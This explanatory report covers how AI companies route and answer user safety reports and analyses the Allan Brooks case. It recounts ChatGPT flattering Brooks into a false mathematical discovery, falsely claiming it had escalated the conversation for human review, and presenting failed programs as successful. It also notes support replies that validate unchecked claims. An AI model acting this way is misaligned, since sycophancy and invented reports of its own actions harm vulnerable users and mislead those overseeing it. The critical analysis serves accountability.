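# How AI companies answer user safety reports, and why support replies endorse claims no one has checked

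## Where does a report about an AI model's behavior go?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some later write to the company behind the chatbot about something it did. They may write that the model lied to them, that it encouraged a relative to stop taking medication, or that another user got it to make a sexual image of them. A message like these from someone outside the company is a behavior report. It arrives through an intake channel: a button under the chatbot's answer, a help chat, an email address, a web form or a portal for security researchers. A person or automated system at the company then sorts it by type and urgency, a step known as triage, and assigns it to whoever should handle it.

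Six companies run most of the well-known chatbots in the West: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Meta AI) and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI (Grok). Musk's company was called xAI until SpaceX absorbed it and renamed it SpaceXAI. It became SpaceXSI in October 2026, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Some of its help pages still use the name xAI.

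### Buttons, chats, forms and mailboxes

The quickest channel is the button under the model's answer, and companies differ in what they collect when someone presses it. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* tells users that their feedback includes the associated conversation. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Reviewers can therefore see what the model wrote but may not know whom to answer. Microsoft (2026) tells individual Copilot users that its operations teams review feedback. According to Microsoft's documentation for organizations, IT administrators can turn the feedback option off.

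People who want an answer usually open the help chat, where software responds first. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* says that every new chat starts with a virtual assistant and that a human agent may join if the assistant fails. Anthropic uses a bot named Fin. According to Anthropic's *How to get support*, subscribers to its paid individual plans can also reach support staff, who investigate and reply in the same thread. Free users get Fin and the help articles, and staff help them only with some account problems, such as deletions they can't carry out themselves. Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support* says that most members of organizations on the Enterprise plan have also had only AI support since June 8, 2026. The exceptions are contacts named by the organization and, if it keeps the default access, its administrators.

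OpenAI also has a phone line, which an AI agent answers. The agent cannot submit a report, connect the caller to a person or start an escalation, meaning a handover to a team with more authority or better access to evidence. OpenAI's *AI phone support* warns people whose call ends early: "Do not assume a report, escalation, account review, or follow-up was created." OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives European users the American number as a second way to make contact, but the company's phone page lists only the United States, Canada and Australia as supported countries.

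Web forms mostly serve people who want a company to act on content that breaks a rule or a law. In *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for links, an explanation and, if the reporter thinks the content is illegal, the specific law. Reporters must attest that their report is truthful. OpenAI says they should receive a message confirming receipt, and warns that it may not act without enough information.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested the form in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, collected 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and reported each one separately. Over the next two weeks, OpenAI sent one reply, which did not identify the report it answered, and no other acknowledgments, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. All 20 reports came from one account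 on one day, so OpenAI may have merged them. Someone may also have read them without replying.

The firmest promise concerns non-consensual intimate images. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) commits the company to removing such material within 48 hours of a valid request and telling the reporter the outcome. The reporter does not need an account.

Anthropic has a mailbox for safety problems with the model itself. *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks for "enough detail for us to replicate the issue" but does not promise a reply. Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones.

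OpenAI has a separate channel for reporting security incidents. Anthropic has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that consistently get a model past its safeguards, but it covers only those that draw out information about biological threats. Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws that meet published rules.

The table gives the main routes for someone whose complaint is about the model's own answer.

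| Company | Route | What the company asks for | What it offers in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs down, then "Safety or Legal concern"; or the web form | Form: links and an explanation | Form: confirmation of receipt |
| Anthropic | Safety mailbox | Enough detail to replicate the problem | No stated reply |
| Google | "Bad response" button, or "Report a problem" | A signed-in account; a reason is optional | Human review, no stated reply |
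| Microsoft | Feedback tools in Copilot | A description of what went wrong | Review by operations teams, no stated reply |
| Meta | "Submit a report" in the app's settings | Enough detail for staff to recreate the problem | No stated reply |
| SpaceXSI | "Report Issue" in Grok's menu, or the support email | No particular evidence | No stated reply, except on intimate images |

Meta's entry is based on advice a community manager gave a user in a company forum. Meta also has a form for reporting a source or link its assistant relied on, but that form doesn't cover complaints about the conversation itself.

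### Why these reports are hard to check

OpenAI's checklist for support requests suits ordinary software faults. The company asks for steps to reproduce the problem, the time it happened, the browser version and perhaps a recording of the browser's network traffic. If a file upload fails, an engineer can follow the steps and see the same failure.

A language model's answer depends partly on chance, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Microsoft describes the models behind Copilot as probabilistic. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of runs, an engineer who tries the prompt 20 times has about a 67% chance of never seeing it (0.98 to the 20th power), and would need about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failing to reproduce the behavior is therefore weak evidence that the reporter was wrong.

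The prompt is also only part of the model's input. Copilot draws on the recent conversation and can store facts that the user asks it to remember, so pasting the reported question into a new chat doesn't recreate the original conditions. For a three-week conversation, the "steps to reproduce" include every message and whatever the system had stored. The model may also have changed since then. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, or prone to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

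The conversation log is then the best evidence, but the person reading the report may not have it. Google's feedback button sends the conversation along, while an email contains only what the sender pasted in. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) says that the company deletes private chats within 30 days, except for safety, security or legal reasons, and that a limited number of authorized staff may look at conversations. A support worker outside that group would have to take the reporter's word or pass the message on.

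A report also contains the reporter's interpretation of events, or framing. If a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, the log can prove that it wrote the sentence, but not that it felt fear. Reporters often, and understandably, treat the two as the same, because the sentence is what convinced them. A report with a strange framing can still describe a real and serious event. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a New York accountant who came to believe that he was living in a simulation. He asked ChatGPT whether he could jump off a 19-story building and fly if he believed it completely, and it assured him that he would not fall. A reader who dismissed a letter from him because he believed in the simulation would have missed ChatGPT's dangerous answer.

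### Four kinds of report

Reports of harmful behavior that staff can reproduce are the easiest to assess. CCDH's researchers kept their prompts, and in one exchange ChatGPT offered a researcher posing as a 13-year-old a five-day version of a diet of about 500 calories a day. OpenAI's staff could send the same prompts from a similar account and count how often ChatGPT offers the diet. They would need to know that the researchers sometimes added "This is for a presentation" to get the model to comply.

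Psychological harm to a user rarely comes from a single prompt. In March 2025 a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown". She alleged that ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. Rerunning one prompt would do little to check her allegation. A reviewer would need the whole conversation, which a parent may not have access to, and the son may need help long before anyone has finished reading it.

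When a report is about abuse by another user, the model may have done exactly what that user asked. For example, a woman might find a sexual image of herself that a stranger made with Grok. She has never seen the prompts and may never have used Grok. Her report needs to reach someone who can find the stranger's account and take the image down, which is more urgent than examining the model.

The hardest reports to place are claims that a model is conscious or has made a discovery. For example, a man might write that he and a chatbot have found a new law of physics. Nobody on a support desk can check the physics, and the log will show only that the chatbot agreed with him. Triage staff cannot reject all such claims, because people do make real discoveries with these models. But according to DeepLearning.AI's article, long conversations have also persuaded some users of breakthroughs they had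 not made, so the man's report may be a sign that he is unwell. It could belong with the reports of psychological harm, even if he submitted it as a discovery.

### Acknowledgement, assessment and validation

The company can send this man several kinds of reply. An acknowledgement confirms only that his message arrived: "We received your message on November 4." An assessment reports what someone found when they checked it: "A physicist on our staff read the conversation you attached and found that the central equation contradicts known measurements." A validation states or implies that he is right or that his message is important: "Thank you for bringing us this remarkable finding, which our team is taking very seriously."

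Anyone can write the validation without opening the attachment. It is also the warmest of these invented replies, and the man could easily mistake it for the result of a check. Telling a reporter that he is right is fine once somebody has checked his claim, but not before. A reply that calls the behavior normal before anyone has checked has the same defect, though it errs in the company's favor.

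Real replies often combine validation with information about its limits. In May 2026 a user complained on a Microsoft forum that Copilot would not help people without lawyers organize their court filings (Walters, 2026, *Why is Copilot being limited?*). An answer labeled as AI-generated appeared 19 seconds later, explaining why the limits exist. The next day a human moderator called the user's suggestions "understandable", then explained that moderators cannot reach back-end systems and pointed to the feedback buttons. The sympathy mildly validates the complaint, but the same message contains the fact a reader needs to discount that validation. The Meta community manager, MetaStoreHelp, was similarly careful, writing that, based on the user's pictures, the problem "might be a bug".

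### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some people take their complaints to OpenAI's community forum. Its index lists thread titles from November 2026 that include a request for a way to reach a human agent and a complaint about "no confirmed escalation". Others, like the mother who wrote about her son, go to the government.

The technology site Gizmodo used a public records request to obtain 93 complaints about ChatGPT made to the FTC over one year. Some described mental health crises, while others concerned scams or trouble canceling subscriptions. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, seven complaints, including the mother's, alleged that a chatbot had caused or amplified delusions or paranoia. For *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, FedScoop obtained a broader set of documents with about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

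These counts cover different companies and periods, so the difference between 93 and 200 is not a trend, and seven out of 93 is not a rate. They are also very small compared with the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT when Gizmodo published its article. Most people who have a bad experience with a chatbot presumably never write to a federal agency, and the FTC has not necessarily investigated the allegations it receives. The totals also don't show how many of these people tried the company first. The complaints do show that some users and relatives saw a chatbot's effect on someone's mind as a matter for a consumer regulator. The FTC keeps the complaints in a database meant to guide law enforcement investigations, which is a poor substitute for review by someone who can open the conversation log.

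## Who or what reads the report and writes the reply?

Suppose a woman tells OpenAI's help chat that ChatGPT has convinced her brother his neighbors are spying on him. Software reads her message first and may write the only reply she gets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they handle support messages, but those descriptions mostly concern refunds, invoices and account problems, so what happens to a message like hers is partly guesswork.

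### From message to reply

The first reader is an AI support agent, a language-model system that answers customers and may act on their accounts. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it handles millions of requests a year through chat, email, phone and help features inside its products. All these channels use the same components, so an improvement to one spreads to the others, and a flaw in the agent's wording presumably would too.

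Anthropic has customers do some of the sorting. At the start of a chat with Fin, which the software company Intercom makes, Anthropic asks them to pick their issue from a list and, for some issues, to add details. This works if customers know what kind of problem they are reporting. The woman might look for an option about safety, while her brother, writing about the same conversations, might want to report his neighbors.

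Companies can also use a classifier, a program that assigns each message to a category. In a second article published the same day, OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that sort millions of support tickets by product area and theme. The language model GPT-5 summarizes the tickets so a manager can ask what is driving complaints this quarter. In one case, the tool traced slow adoption of a feature among business customers to a buggy setup process. Staff compared the tool's early results with manual classifications and found they "lined up", but OpenAI gave no error rate.

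A few sorting errors matter little when a company wants to spot trends. If the software files 2% of billing complaints under the wrong heading, the quarterly chart hardly changes. But the safety team may never see the woman's message if the software files it under "account problems".

The agent answers messages using a knowledge base of help articles, policies and other guidance. OpenAI keeps adding guidance based on real conversations. Every week, Anthropic's support team reviews the questions Fin couldn't answer and uses them to update its content, according to *AI-first by design*, Intercom's customer story about Anthropic. A knowledge base suits questions with a known answer, such as how to download an invoice. But its help articles don't record what ChatGPT wrote to the woman's brother. At most, the agent can find advice there on what to do next, such as where to report a safety problem.

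The agent then writes a reply or takes an action. OpenAI's agent first answered questions, and the company later extended it to handle refunds and invoices and look up service incidents. OpenAI uses another set of classifiers to check for tone, correctness and adherence to policy. It also runs evals, which are repeatable tests of the system's work, and builds some of them from good and bad conversations that support workers have flagged. The evals test whether the agent solved the problem and did so "politely, clearly, and consistently". OpenAI has not explained whether these checks can stop a bad reply before it goes out or only score it afterwards.

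Such checks should catch a rude reply or a wrong refund policy, but they may miss a reply like this invented one: "Thank you for reporting this serious safety issue. I'm so sorry that ChatGPT encouraged your brother's fears." It is polite and contradicts nothing in the knowledge base, but it validates an account that nobody has checked. A correctness check would catch that only if its designers had set it up to compare the reply with what the company has verified. Because language models tend to be sycophantic, an agent is likely to write this kind of sentence.

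For some customers, the last step is a handoff to a support worker. By default, Fin hands over a conversation when the customer asks for a person or shows frustration, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* in Intercom's documentation. A calm, detailed report from someone who doesn't ask for a person would trigger neither default, so a company that wants its staff to read such reports has to add its own rule. At Anthropic, the wait after a handoff depends on the customer's plan and the severity of the issue. Anthropic warns that opening a second request about the same problem usually slows the answer, because someone has to triage the duplicate.

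### Four replies to one developer

Outsiders rarely get to read a whole exchange with an AI company's support desk, but Vladimir Iglovikov published one from April 2026 in *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*. Iglovikov maintains Albumentations, a free image-processing library, and had applied to an OpenAI fund for open-source projects. He received an email that said "You're in" and offered six months of ChatGPT Pro. When he clicked the button to activate the offer, he got a message saying it was not available for his plan.

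Over the next few days he received four replies signed "Mayumi, OpenAI Support". The first restated his problem, including the words "I understand you were approved", and then described promotions for students and business users, which he had not applied for. He asked for a yes or no answer on whether OpenAI had approved his application. The third reply said the application had "most likely" not produced a benefit. The fourth said his email did sound like an approval, listed possible explanations and said his feedback was valuable.

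In its first reply, support accepted that OpenAI had approved Iglovikov, and in its third, it cast doubt on the approval. Neither reply mentioned a check of his application. Iglovikov had asked support to look up the application's status, and later asked for an escalation if support could not verify it. The fourth reply contained neither a result nor an offer to escalate. The status should have been easy to check, since OpenAI presumably keeps a record of whom it has approved for its own fund.

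Iglovikov concluded that an AI agent had written the replies. His best evidence is a phrase in the third one, "this is automatically reviewed by our system". But "this" could refer to his application to the fund, and a support worker pasting template replies could have produced much the same thread. The fourth reply described him as a ChatGPT Plus subscriber. That detail may have come from one of his earlier messages or from his account record, in which case someone or something had looked at part of the record.

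All four replies to the developer were courteous and referred to his particular problem, but he still didn't know who had written them or what the writers had checked. This shows how little a customer can learn from the way a reply is written, though one developer's trouble with a promotion is weak evidence about how OpenAI handles safety reports.

### How much of the work is automated?

In July 2026, OpenAI announced Presence, a product that other businesses can use to run AI agents. OpenAI uses it for its own English-language phone support, where it "resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance" (OpenAI, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Presence to Help Enterprises Deploy Reliable AI Agents* (2026) also ties the figure to the phone service. The figure leaves out chat, email and web forms, so it is not the share of all OpenAI support that runs without people.

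It also reveals almost nothing about safety reports, since the phone agent cannot submit them. OpenAI sends callers with safety issues to the reporting tool inside ChatGPT or to its web form. The July announcement did not define "resolved", so OpenAI might count such a call as resolved because the agent gave the right directions.

OpenAI also wrote that it had cut "human handoffs" by 15 percentage points in 10 days, which is hard to reconcile with the current phone service, where the agent can no longer connect anyone to a person. The company may have removed that option after July, or it may have used "handoff" more loosely, for something such as sending a caller to the help chat. The drop is good if the agent got better at answering routine questions but bad if some of those callers needed a person, and OpenAI did not break the figure down by type of call.

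The most detailed figures for Anthropic come from Intercom, which has an interest in making Fin look good. In an undated customer story, Intercom reports that about a year after Anthropic chose Fin in 2024, the bot was resolving 57% of the conversations it took part in, or about 40,000 to 50,000 a month. At that rate, Fin would have taken part in roughly 70,000 to 88,000 conversations a month and left 30,000 to 38,000 unresolved. In an earlier story, Intercom put the rate at 50.8% a little over a month after Anthropic started using the bot.

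These figures are probably out of date. By June 2026, Intercom's *22 reasons to hire Fin* advertised an average resolution rate of 76% across more than 12,000 customers and listed Anthropic among them. Anthropic's rate could be above or below that average, because the rate depends as much on the mix of people asking for help as on the quality of the bot. Anthropic's customers include both programmers with difficult technical faults and people who have forgotten how to cancel a subscription.

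The customer story gives more detail on how Anthropic divides the work. Fin handles many subscription, billing and account requests from start to finish, including retrieving account data and translating error codes. People handle enterprise customers and edge cases, such as unusual compliance questions. A report that Claude has fed someone's delusion could count as an edge case, but the story doesn't mention reports about Claude's behavior or describe any rule that would identify such a report from a free user.

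Meta has given its support software more to do. Meta (2026) announced in March that an AI assistant for Facebook and Instagram users typically responds in under five seconds. On Facebook it can reset passwords and file reports of scams, impersonation or "problematic content" on a user's behalf. People remain involved in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The announcement covers content and accounts on Meta's social networks, but not how the assistant handles complaints about answers from Meta AI. Letting software act on requests also creates a risk that it will act on false ones. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, reported that attackers got into accounts after an AI tool failed to verify email addresses during password resets.

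Microsoft's public statements are about savings and satisfaction. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025) reports, citing an unnamed source, that an executive told employees AI had saved more than $500 million in the company's call centers in a year. Microsoft has also given its support staff around the world its Copilot assistant, according to CX Today's *Microsoft Outlines Its Vision for Customer Service in the AI Agent-Led Enterprise*. With tools like this, a reply can be partly a person's work and partly a machine's. A support worker may send a model's draft after changing two words, or may use the model only to find the right help article, and the name at the bottom of the message would be the same either way.

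### What "resolved" means

Fin's resolution rate depends mostly on what the customer does after the bot's last answer, so it isn't necessarily the share of customers whose problems were solved. Sher sets out the rules for counting resolutions. Intercom also uses these rules for billing, normally charging $0.99 per resolution.

| What the customer does | How Intercom counts it |
|---|---|
| Confirms that Fin's answer helped | Confirmed resolution |
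| Leaves after Fin's answer without asking for more help | Assumed resolution |
| Leaves frustrated, and Fin doesn't detect it | Assumed resolution |
| Asks for a person after Fin's answer, then doesn't supply the details Fin is set to collect first | Resolution |
| Asks for a person, and Fin hands over | Escalation, not a resolution |
| Returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the resolution |
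| Ignores a clarifying question from Fin | Abandoned, not a resolution |

These rules are reasonable for billing. If someone asks how to change a password, gets instructions and leaves, the instructions probably worked. Intercom also gives up its fee if the person comes back to the same conversation, even in a later billing period.

They work badly for the woman with the worried brother. Suppose she had written to a company that uses Fin, and the bot had replied with a crisis line number and a link to a reporting form. She might fill in the form, give up, or close the chat because her brother has just walked out of the house. Intercom would count each of these as an assumed resolution, whether or not anyone had assessed her report.

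If a customer gave up on the chat and sent an email three days later, the first conversation could stay marked as resolved. A user called evidueMaker (2026) raised this problem on Intercom's forum in August, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. One person who replied had audited about 2,000 conversations a month and found only a "handful" in which Fin had claimed a resolution while the customer was still struggling. That person mostly blamed customers who had not followed Fin's directions or had disliked a correct answer. Another user had seen this happen occasionally and suspected faulty settings. Several participants, including evidueMaker, were building or selling tools to audit support conversations, so they had a reason to look for trouble. Still, the low count is some evidence that the measure works tolerably well for ordinary software support.

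A later reply in the thread raised a problem that matters more for safety reports. Fin can tell a customer that a refund is on its way, and the customer can leave happy, whether or not the payment system issued it. The writer suggested comparing the bot's promises with the company's payment records. A company could likewise check promises like "I've passed this to our safety team" by looking for each report in the safety team's queue, but the customer cannot.

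The measure also gives support managers an incentive not to pass reports to a person. Anthropic tracks Fin's performance alongside its main support statistics, and its staff once spent a "hack week" improving the bot, after which the resolution rate rose by 10%. Sending every report of psychological harm to a person would be good practice, but it would not raise that rate. The effect of a few such reports would be too small to notice, but if there were many, a manager would have to explain why the rate was falling.

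### Finding the serious reports

OpenAI's clearest published method for separating safety reports from billing questions is to have the sender choose between its reporting tools and its help chat. Many people will choose the wrong one, some because they don't know the reporting form exists and others because they think of their message as a discovery or a plea for help. OpenAI's two articles from 2025 and Intercom's account of Anthropic's support don't explain how the support software recognizes a safety report that arrives in the help chat. They also give no figures for how many such reports arrive, how many the software misses, or how often the person who receives one can open the conversation log.

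Those numbers matter because serious reports are probably rare. Two case numbers published by customers give a very rough idea of the volume at OpenAI. Iglovikov's case, from April 2026, was number 7,653,765. The title of a November thread on OpenAI's community forum includes case number 14,228,255. If OpenAI numbers its cases in order, which it may not, it opened about 6.6 million cases in seven months, or a little under a million a month.

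In an invented example, a company receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are serious safety reports. Its classifier catches 95% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which sounds good.

- It flags 950 of the 1,000 serious reports and misses 50.
- It also flags 5% of the other 999,000 messages, which is 49,950.
- The queue for human review therefore holds 50,900 messages, of which 950, or about 1.9%, are serious.

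This is a base-rate effect. When a test looks for something rare, even a small error rate among the ordinary cases produces more false alarms than true ones. The classifier is still useful, because about one in 54 flagged messages is a serious report, compared with one in 1,000 of all messages. But at five minutes a message, reading the flagged queue takes about 4,240 hours, or a month's work for around 27 full-time employees.

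The company could make the classifier stricter. Suppose it wrongly flags only 0.5% of ordinary messages but catches 80% of the serious ones. The queue shrinks to 5,795 messages, of which about 14% are serious, and three people can read it in a month. But the classifier now misses 200 serious reports instead of 50. The people who sent them get the AI support agent's usual reply, which might be generic troubleshooting advice.

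A company has to decide how many missed reports are acceptable, and that depends partly on how many people it is willing to pay to read the queue. Companies that choose very differently could publish the same resolution rate.

The flag is also a poor basis for a reply. If the company in the first example automatically told everyone in the queue that they had raised a serious safety issue, it would be wrong about 98% of the time. Even in the other 2% of cases, nobody would have assessed the report. A classifier that reads only the message can detect that the woman describes a man in danger, but not whether ChatGPT wrote what she believes it wrote. An accurate first reply could say that software has marked her message for urgent review and that nobody has read the conversation yet.

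## What happened when Allan Brooks reported ChatGPT to OpenAI?

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, wrote to OpenAI in May 2025, after ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. The reply he received is one of the best-documented responses to a behavior report. Brooks later gave journalists his whole chat history, which ran to more than 3,000 pages and a million words. Hill and Freedman (2025) analyzed it for the New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, republished by the Indian outlet DT Next. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly as a safety researcher, then went through the same transcript. Their work lets readers compare what Brooks told OpenAI's support desk with what ChatGPT had written to him.

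On May 6, Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi, and over three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it. ChatGPT praised his idea that numbers change over time, named it "chronoarithmics" and told him it could break the encryption protecting payments and private communications. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. At its urging, he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. According to Hill and Freedman, only one person responded, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof.

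On May 24 Brooks described the theory to Google's Gemini as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Gemini had been much more enthusiastic earlier in the month, when he asked it leading questions. Brooks spent the next half hour copying each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was false.

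### ChatGPT's false reports to OpenAI

Brooks first tried to report ChatGPT through ChatGPT. He wrote that someone needed to tell OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation and that OpenAI would take it seriously. reallyducksoup's *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post with long excerpts from Adler's analysis, includes the next exchanges. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT answered that his expressions of distress had set off an automatic moderation flag and it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the "status of self report", and ChatGPT wrote that there were now several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

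Brooks's lawyers quote more of that last answer in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, part of his later lawsuit against OpenAI. In the answer, ChatGPT listed five kinds of problem, including "false technical validation" and "unsafe real-world instruction", and wrote that safety staff would review the session by hand. The complaint presents the answer as a response to a different message, in which Brooks demanded proof. He may have sent both messages, but ChatGPT opened by thanking him for asking and offering to explain "exactly where things stand", which fits a request for an update better than a demand for proof.

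ChatGPT had no way to send a conversation to a human reviewer. Adler knew this from his years at OpenAI, but he found ChatGPT's messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, as Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. ChatGPT also can't tell whether a conversation has been flagged automatically, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. One of OpenAI's systems may have flagged the conversation anyway, but then ChatGPT's statement about an automatic flag was correct only by chance.

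This fictional report was worded better than many real acknowledgements. It gave a severity level, the grounds for concern and the next step, but Brooks could not check any of this. A case number would have been more useful because he could have quoted it to OpenAI's support desk. ChatGPT might have invented the number too, but a support worker could have discovered that in a minute.

Brooks was suspicious enough to write to OpenAI directly, but a more trusting user might have accepted ChatGPT's assurances and never contacted the company. Adler mentions another distressed user, killed by police in April 2025, who believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT.

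In the complaint, Brooks's lawyers make a similar mistake when they argue that OpenAI was aware of his condition. They cite a long account that ChatGPT wrote after Brooks confronted it, describing what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT could have drawn every item from Brooks's own messages without any OpenAI employee seeing them.

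### The emails to support

Brooks told OpenAI's support desk that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said ChatGPT had insisted the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security vulnerabilities to the NSA. He wrote that the experience had harmed him psychologically and that other people might not get out in time, and he offered the full transcripts.

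Brooks's report was easier to check than most reports of psychological harm. He no longer believed in the discovery, he had the conversation log, and he described specific things ChatGPT had written. A support worker could have searched the log for "NSA" or "energy shield" and quickly found out whether he was telling the truth.

The published accounts give the following order for the replies, but no dates.

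| Reply | What it contained | Who seems to have written it |
|---|---|---|
| First messages | Automated screening | Software |
| Next reply | How to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him | Accounts differ |
| After he objected | A general explanation of hallucination, with advice to use the thumbs-down button | Accounts differ |
| Later reply | A statement that his case revealed a "critical failure" | Apparently a person |

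The advice about names and memories did not address the harm Brooks had reported. He asked whether anyone had read his email and wrote that "a canned personalization response is not acceptable." He called his email "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked OpenAI to escalate it immediately to its Trust & Safety or legal team.

The next reply was slightly more relevant. It discussed hallucination, the industry's word for false statements that a model presents as fact, and explained why OpenAI encourages users to "approach ChatGPT critically". Brooks had already tried that by asking for more than 50 reality checks. The thumbs-down button would have given OpenAI a marked example to review, but one bad answer from more than 5,000 exchanges would not have shown how three weeks of them had affected him.

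It is unclear who wrote these two replies. Hill and Freedman write that the early responses were formulaic and "seemed to have been produced by AI". The complaint alleges that Brooks had to send several emails to get past automated responses and reach a person. Adler, however, says OpenAI replied to Brooks "personally" with the advice about names and memories, and he told Nolan that the "human safety nets" seemed not to have worked. These accounts could each be partly right if a support worker picked a template reply or approved a model's draft.

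### The "critical failure" reply

Milton quotes the later reply most fully. It begins, "We understand the gravity of the situation you've described," and then mentions the psychological impact, "the AI's reinforcement of false narratives" and the possible real-world consequences. This part is fairly careful, since "you've described" attributes the account to Brooks. He had raised all of this in his email, so the writer could have composed the reply's opening without reading the transcript.

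The writer then stops attributing claims to Brooks and states that the case "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors". To know that, someone would have to compare what ChatGPT wrote with typical errors. The claim also contradicts the previous reply, which treated the problem as an ordinary hallucination. Perhaps a more experienced person had taken over the case, or perhaps Brooks's angry email prompted a more sympathetic answer.

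The writer ends the same sentence with a claim about the cause, saying the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". This implies that OpenAI had safeguards meant to catch conversations like this one and that they failed badly. The quoted part of the reply doesn't name a safeguard.

OpenAI may not have had the relevant safeguard. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries later reported in the New York Times, in a passage that reallyducksoup reproduces, that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If so, one "failure" was that nobody had built the safeguard. The words "aim to implement" are consistent with that but too vague to confirm it. An engineer would need to know whether to repair an existing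 detector or build a new one.

Other causes are plausible. ChatGPT may still have been too sycophantic, even though OpenAI had withdrawn the worst update in April. It could also draw on Brooks's previous chats, so opening a new conversation did not give him a fresh start. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, said chatbots are more likely to go wrong as an interaction gets longer.

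Hill and Freedman tested whether ChatGPT's competitors would have done better. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked each model for the next response. Whichever part of the conversation they used, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. In one example, Brooks had written that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, and both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The test was small, but it suggests that the cause was not specific to OpenAI's safeguards. Someone who had investigated the case might have reached a more complicated conclusion than the one in the support reply.

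Nothing in the quoted passage shows that anybody had read the transcript. It contains no date, no line from the conversation and no fact that Brooks had not supplied. Reading all of the roughly 1.1 million words would have taken about 73 hours at 250 words a minute. But reading the last evening's messages, or searching for a few of the claims in Brooks's email, would have been enough to write something more specific.

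### Was it still a good reply?

This reply was better than the two before it. Brooks had described a serious problem and received advice about his settings. This time, somebody recognized that the problem was serious and didn't blame him for trusting ChatGPT. A cautious company would probably not put "critical failure" in a standard template, so the phrase is some evidence that the writer had thought about this particular case. The writer may even have looked at the transcript without saying so.

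The less generous reading is that support agreed with an upset customer who was asking for the legal department because that was the easiest way to answer him. The reply contained no new facts, which supports this reading. Its strong wording counts only slightly against it, because strong words are easy to write without checking anything, as ChatGPT had done when it called the same conversation a "high-severity incident".

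No source found so far shows whether a model drafted the reply. Hill and Freedman thought it seemed human-written. The complaint says it came from an actual person, but a person can send a model's draft. Milton notes that the sign-off had no surname. This proves little either way, because many support workers give only a first name, and so did the sender of the four replies that Iglovikov attributed to an AI.

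Brooks turned out to be right about ChatGPT's behavior, but the reply he got was evidence of that only if support would have been less likely to send it to someone who was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a report like his has a 60% chance of being accurate. If support sends the "critical failure" reply to 90% of people who persist, whether or not their reports are accurate, the reply should leave the estimate at 60%. If support instead checks the logs first and sends the reply to 90% of the accurate reporters but only 10% of the inaccurate ones, it should raise the estimate to about 93% (0.54 divided by 0.58).

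In mid-May, Brooks was sending government agencies detailed, urgent reports that he had broken modern encryption. He was sincere, but the reports were false. If he had sent one to OpenAI, a support desk that endorsed every sincere and alarming message would have endorsed it too, and might have deepened his delusion. The mathematician who asked Brooks to prove his claim gave him a better answer, because Brooks could not have provided proof without a real discovery.

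### What the transcript confirmed

The transcript supports the main points of Brooks's report. Hill and Freedman found that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact the NSA, drafted his warnings and promoted inventions such as a force-field vest. They asked Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, to look at the theory, and he wasn't convinced by the formulas or the computer programs meant to prove it. ChatGPT had first written real programs to attack the encryption problem, but when those made little progress, it wrote as if they had succeeded.

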